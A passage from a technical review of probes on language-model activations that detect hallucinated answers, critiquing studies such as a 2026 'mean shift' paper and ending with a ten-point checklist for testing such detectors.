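| One token at a time | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Sequence model (BiLSTM) | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Sequence model with rules for valid spans | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| The same, with attention | 0.221 | 0.242 |

The smaller observer gave the best result, but Mistral, which wrote the text, did better with the two simpler classifiers. The test contained only 57 of the tokens in question, and the researchers trained each classifier once, so the differences could easily be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that Mistral had no large advantage in reading its own text.

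A fairer test of private knowledge would use questions without a source and compare the model that wrote the answers with an observer model of similar ability on the same text. The most informative cases would be facts that only one of the models can recall. If the writer's activations predicted fabrication better than the observer's even when neither model knew the fact, this would be evidence that inventing an answer produces its own signal.

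Associated hallucinations would be another useful case to test, because the activations of a model without the misleading association might reveal the error better than those of the model that wrote the text. The same may be true of the repeated errors that Tan and colleagues collected, which two models seldom shared.

O'Neill and colleagues report that changing activations along the observer's direction altered how often models fabricated. A direction found while one model reads other models' text can therefore influence generation. This result does not show that models normally use the direction to detect their own fabrications, for the same reasons that applied to the "unknown" direction in Gemma 2.

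Another result seems to support the idea that models contain information their replies don't reflect. *Grounding Probes* asked each observer directly whether the source supported the answer. The observers' replies had an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.73, at least 0.17 below the probe on the same observer. However, the probe had been trained on 15,090 labelled answers, while the observers received one untested prompt and no examples. Some of the gap therefore comes from the probe's training, and a better prompt might narrow it.

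### Is the signal a simple shift?

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, report some of the highest scores for a simple probe. They used three models with seven or eight billion parameters and ready-made right and wrong answers from TruthfulQA, HaluEval's dialogues and FaithDial, another dialogue dataset. Logistic regression on the best layer averaged an AUROC of 0.952, and none of the 12 more complicated designs they built for comparison did better.

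They explain this by the difference between the average activation for fabricated text, μ₁, and for factual text, μ₀:

δ = μ₁ − μ₀

Scoring each text only by how far its activation lies along δ gave an AUROC of 0.834. Removing this direction from the activations lowered the detection AUROC to 0.499, and the researchers conclude that the signal is overwhelmingly a shift in the mean.

The score of 0.834 is informative, but the fall to 0.499 would happen with any data. Removing δ makes the averages for fabricated and factual texts identical in the training data, so logistic regression fits best with every weight at zero and can only guess. Suppose the only number left is −2 or 2 for fabricated texts and −1 or 1 for factual ones, with both averages zero. Logistic regression cannot separate the texts, even though the fabricated ones are always further from zero. A small neural network could have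 used such a pattern, but it did no better than logistic regression on the full activations, which is better evidence that the signal is simple.

More importantly, the shift may reflect how people and models wrote the examples rather than fabrication. Lee and colleagues appear to have fed in each answer separately, which would avoid the flaw of putting both answers into one prompt. But they still ran their probes on prepared text, and two of the three datasets come from collections in which Hussain and Kantarcioglu found wording to be informative. The HaluEval figure of 0.98 was for questions and answers, so it may not apply to the dialogues.

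Lee and colleagues tested some alternative explanations. Answer length alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.61, and random labels gave 0.50. These checks rule out errors in the test procedure and length as the main cue, but not differences in vocabulary or style. A classifier trained on the words alone would have been a more relevant comparison.

They also tested the direction learned from prepared answers on 817 TruthfulQA answers that Qwen2.5 7B wrote itself, 370 of which were wrong. It scored 0.477, no better than guessing. The same kind of direction had scored about 0.82 on prepared answers with the base version of the model. The direction for the model's own answers was almost perpendicular to the one for prepared answers. So if a shift appears when the model makes its own mistakes, it is not the one that separates prepared texts. A probe trained on the model's own answers might still work,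 since the test only reused the old direction.

The directions also differed between datasets, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.12. Lee and colleagues argue that each dataset contains a different type of hallucination. As evidence, they split TruthfulQA by topic and found that the directions from the two halves had a similarity of 0.85. But both halves share the same authors and format, so differences in writing style between datasets would produce the same pattern.

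Steering provides some evidence that the direction reflects more than style. Pushing Qwen's activations along the direction made it choose fewer true answers on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, and removing the direction made it choose more. But these were again prepared answers from the same dataset, and steering could have changed only how often the model chose answers written in the style of the true ones.

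The high scores of tiny models are another reason for caution. Probes on Qwen2 0.5B, which is too small to have stored many facts, scored 0.87 on TruthfulQA and over 0.9 on both sets of dialogues. In the dialogues, the model may be able to compare the reply with information it was given, but on TruthfulQA it has only the question and the answer. Much of the signal there probably comes from how the answers are worded.

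### A checklist for testing a detector

1. Record which model wrote each answer, and check that the labels belong to those exact answers.
2. To test whether a model's activations reveal its own fabrications, use answers that the model wrote itself.
3. Show the detector one answer at a time, without the reference answer or any hint of the label.
4. Compare it with length, type of task, a classifier that sees only the words, and plain logistic regression on the activations.
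5. Report results for each task and each writer as well as the overall score.
6. Keep all answers based on the same question or source on one side of the split between training and test data.
7. Choose the layer, settings and threshold first, and then test on a dataset that played no part in those choices.
8. Use a control task to check for memorisation.
9. Report confident, repeated errors separately, with the number of cases and the false positive rate.
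10. Before claiming that the writer "knows", train the same kind of probe on another model that reads the same text.
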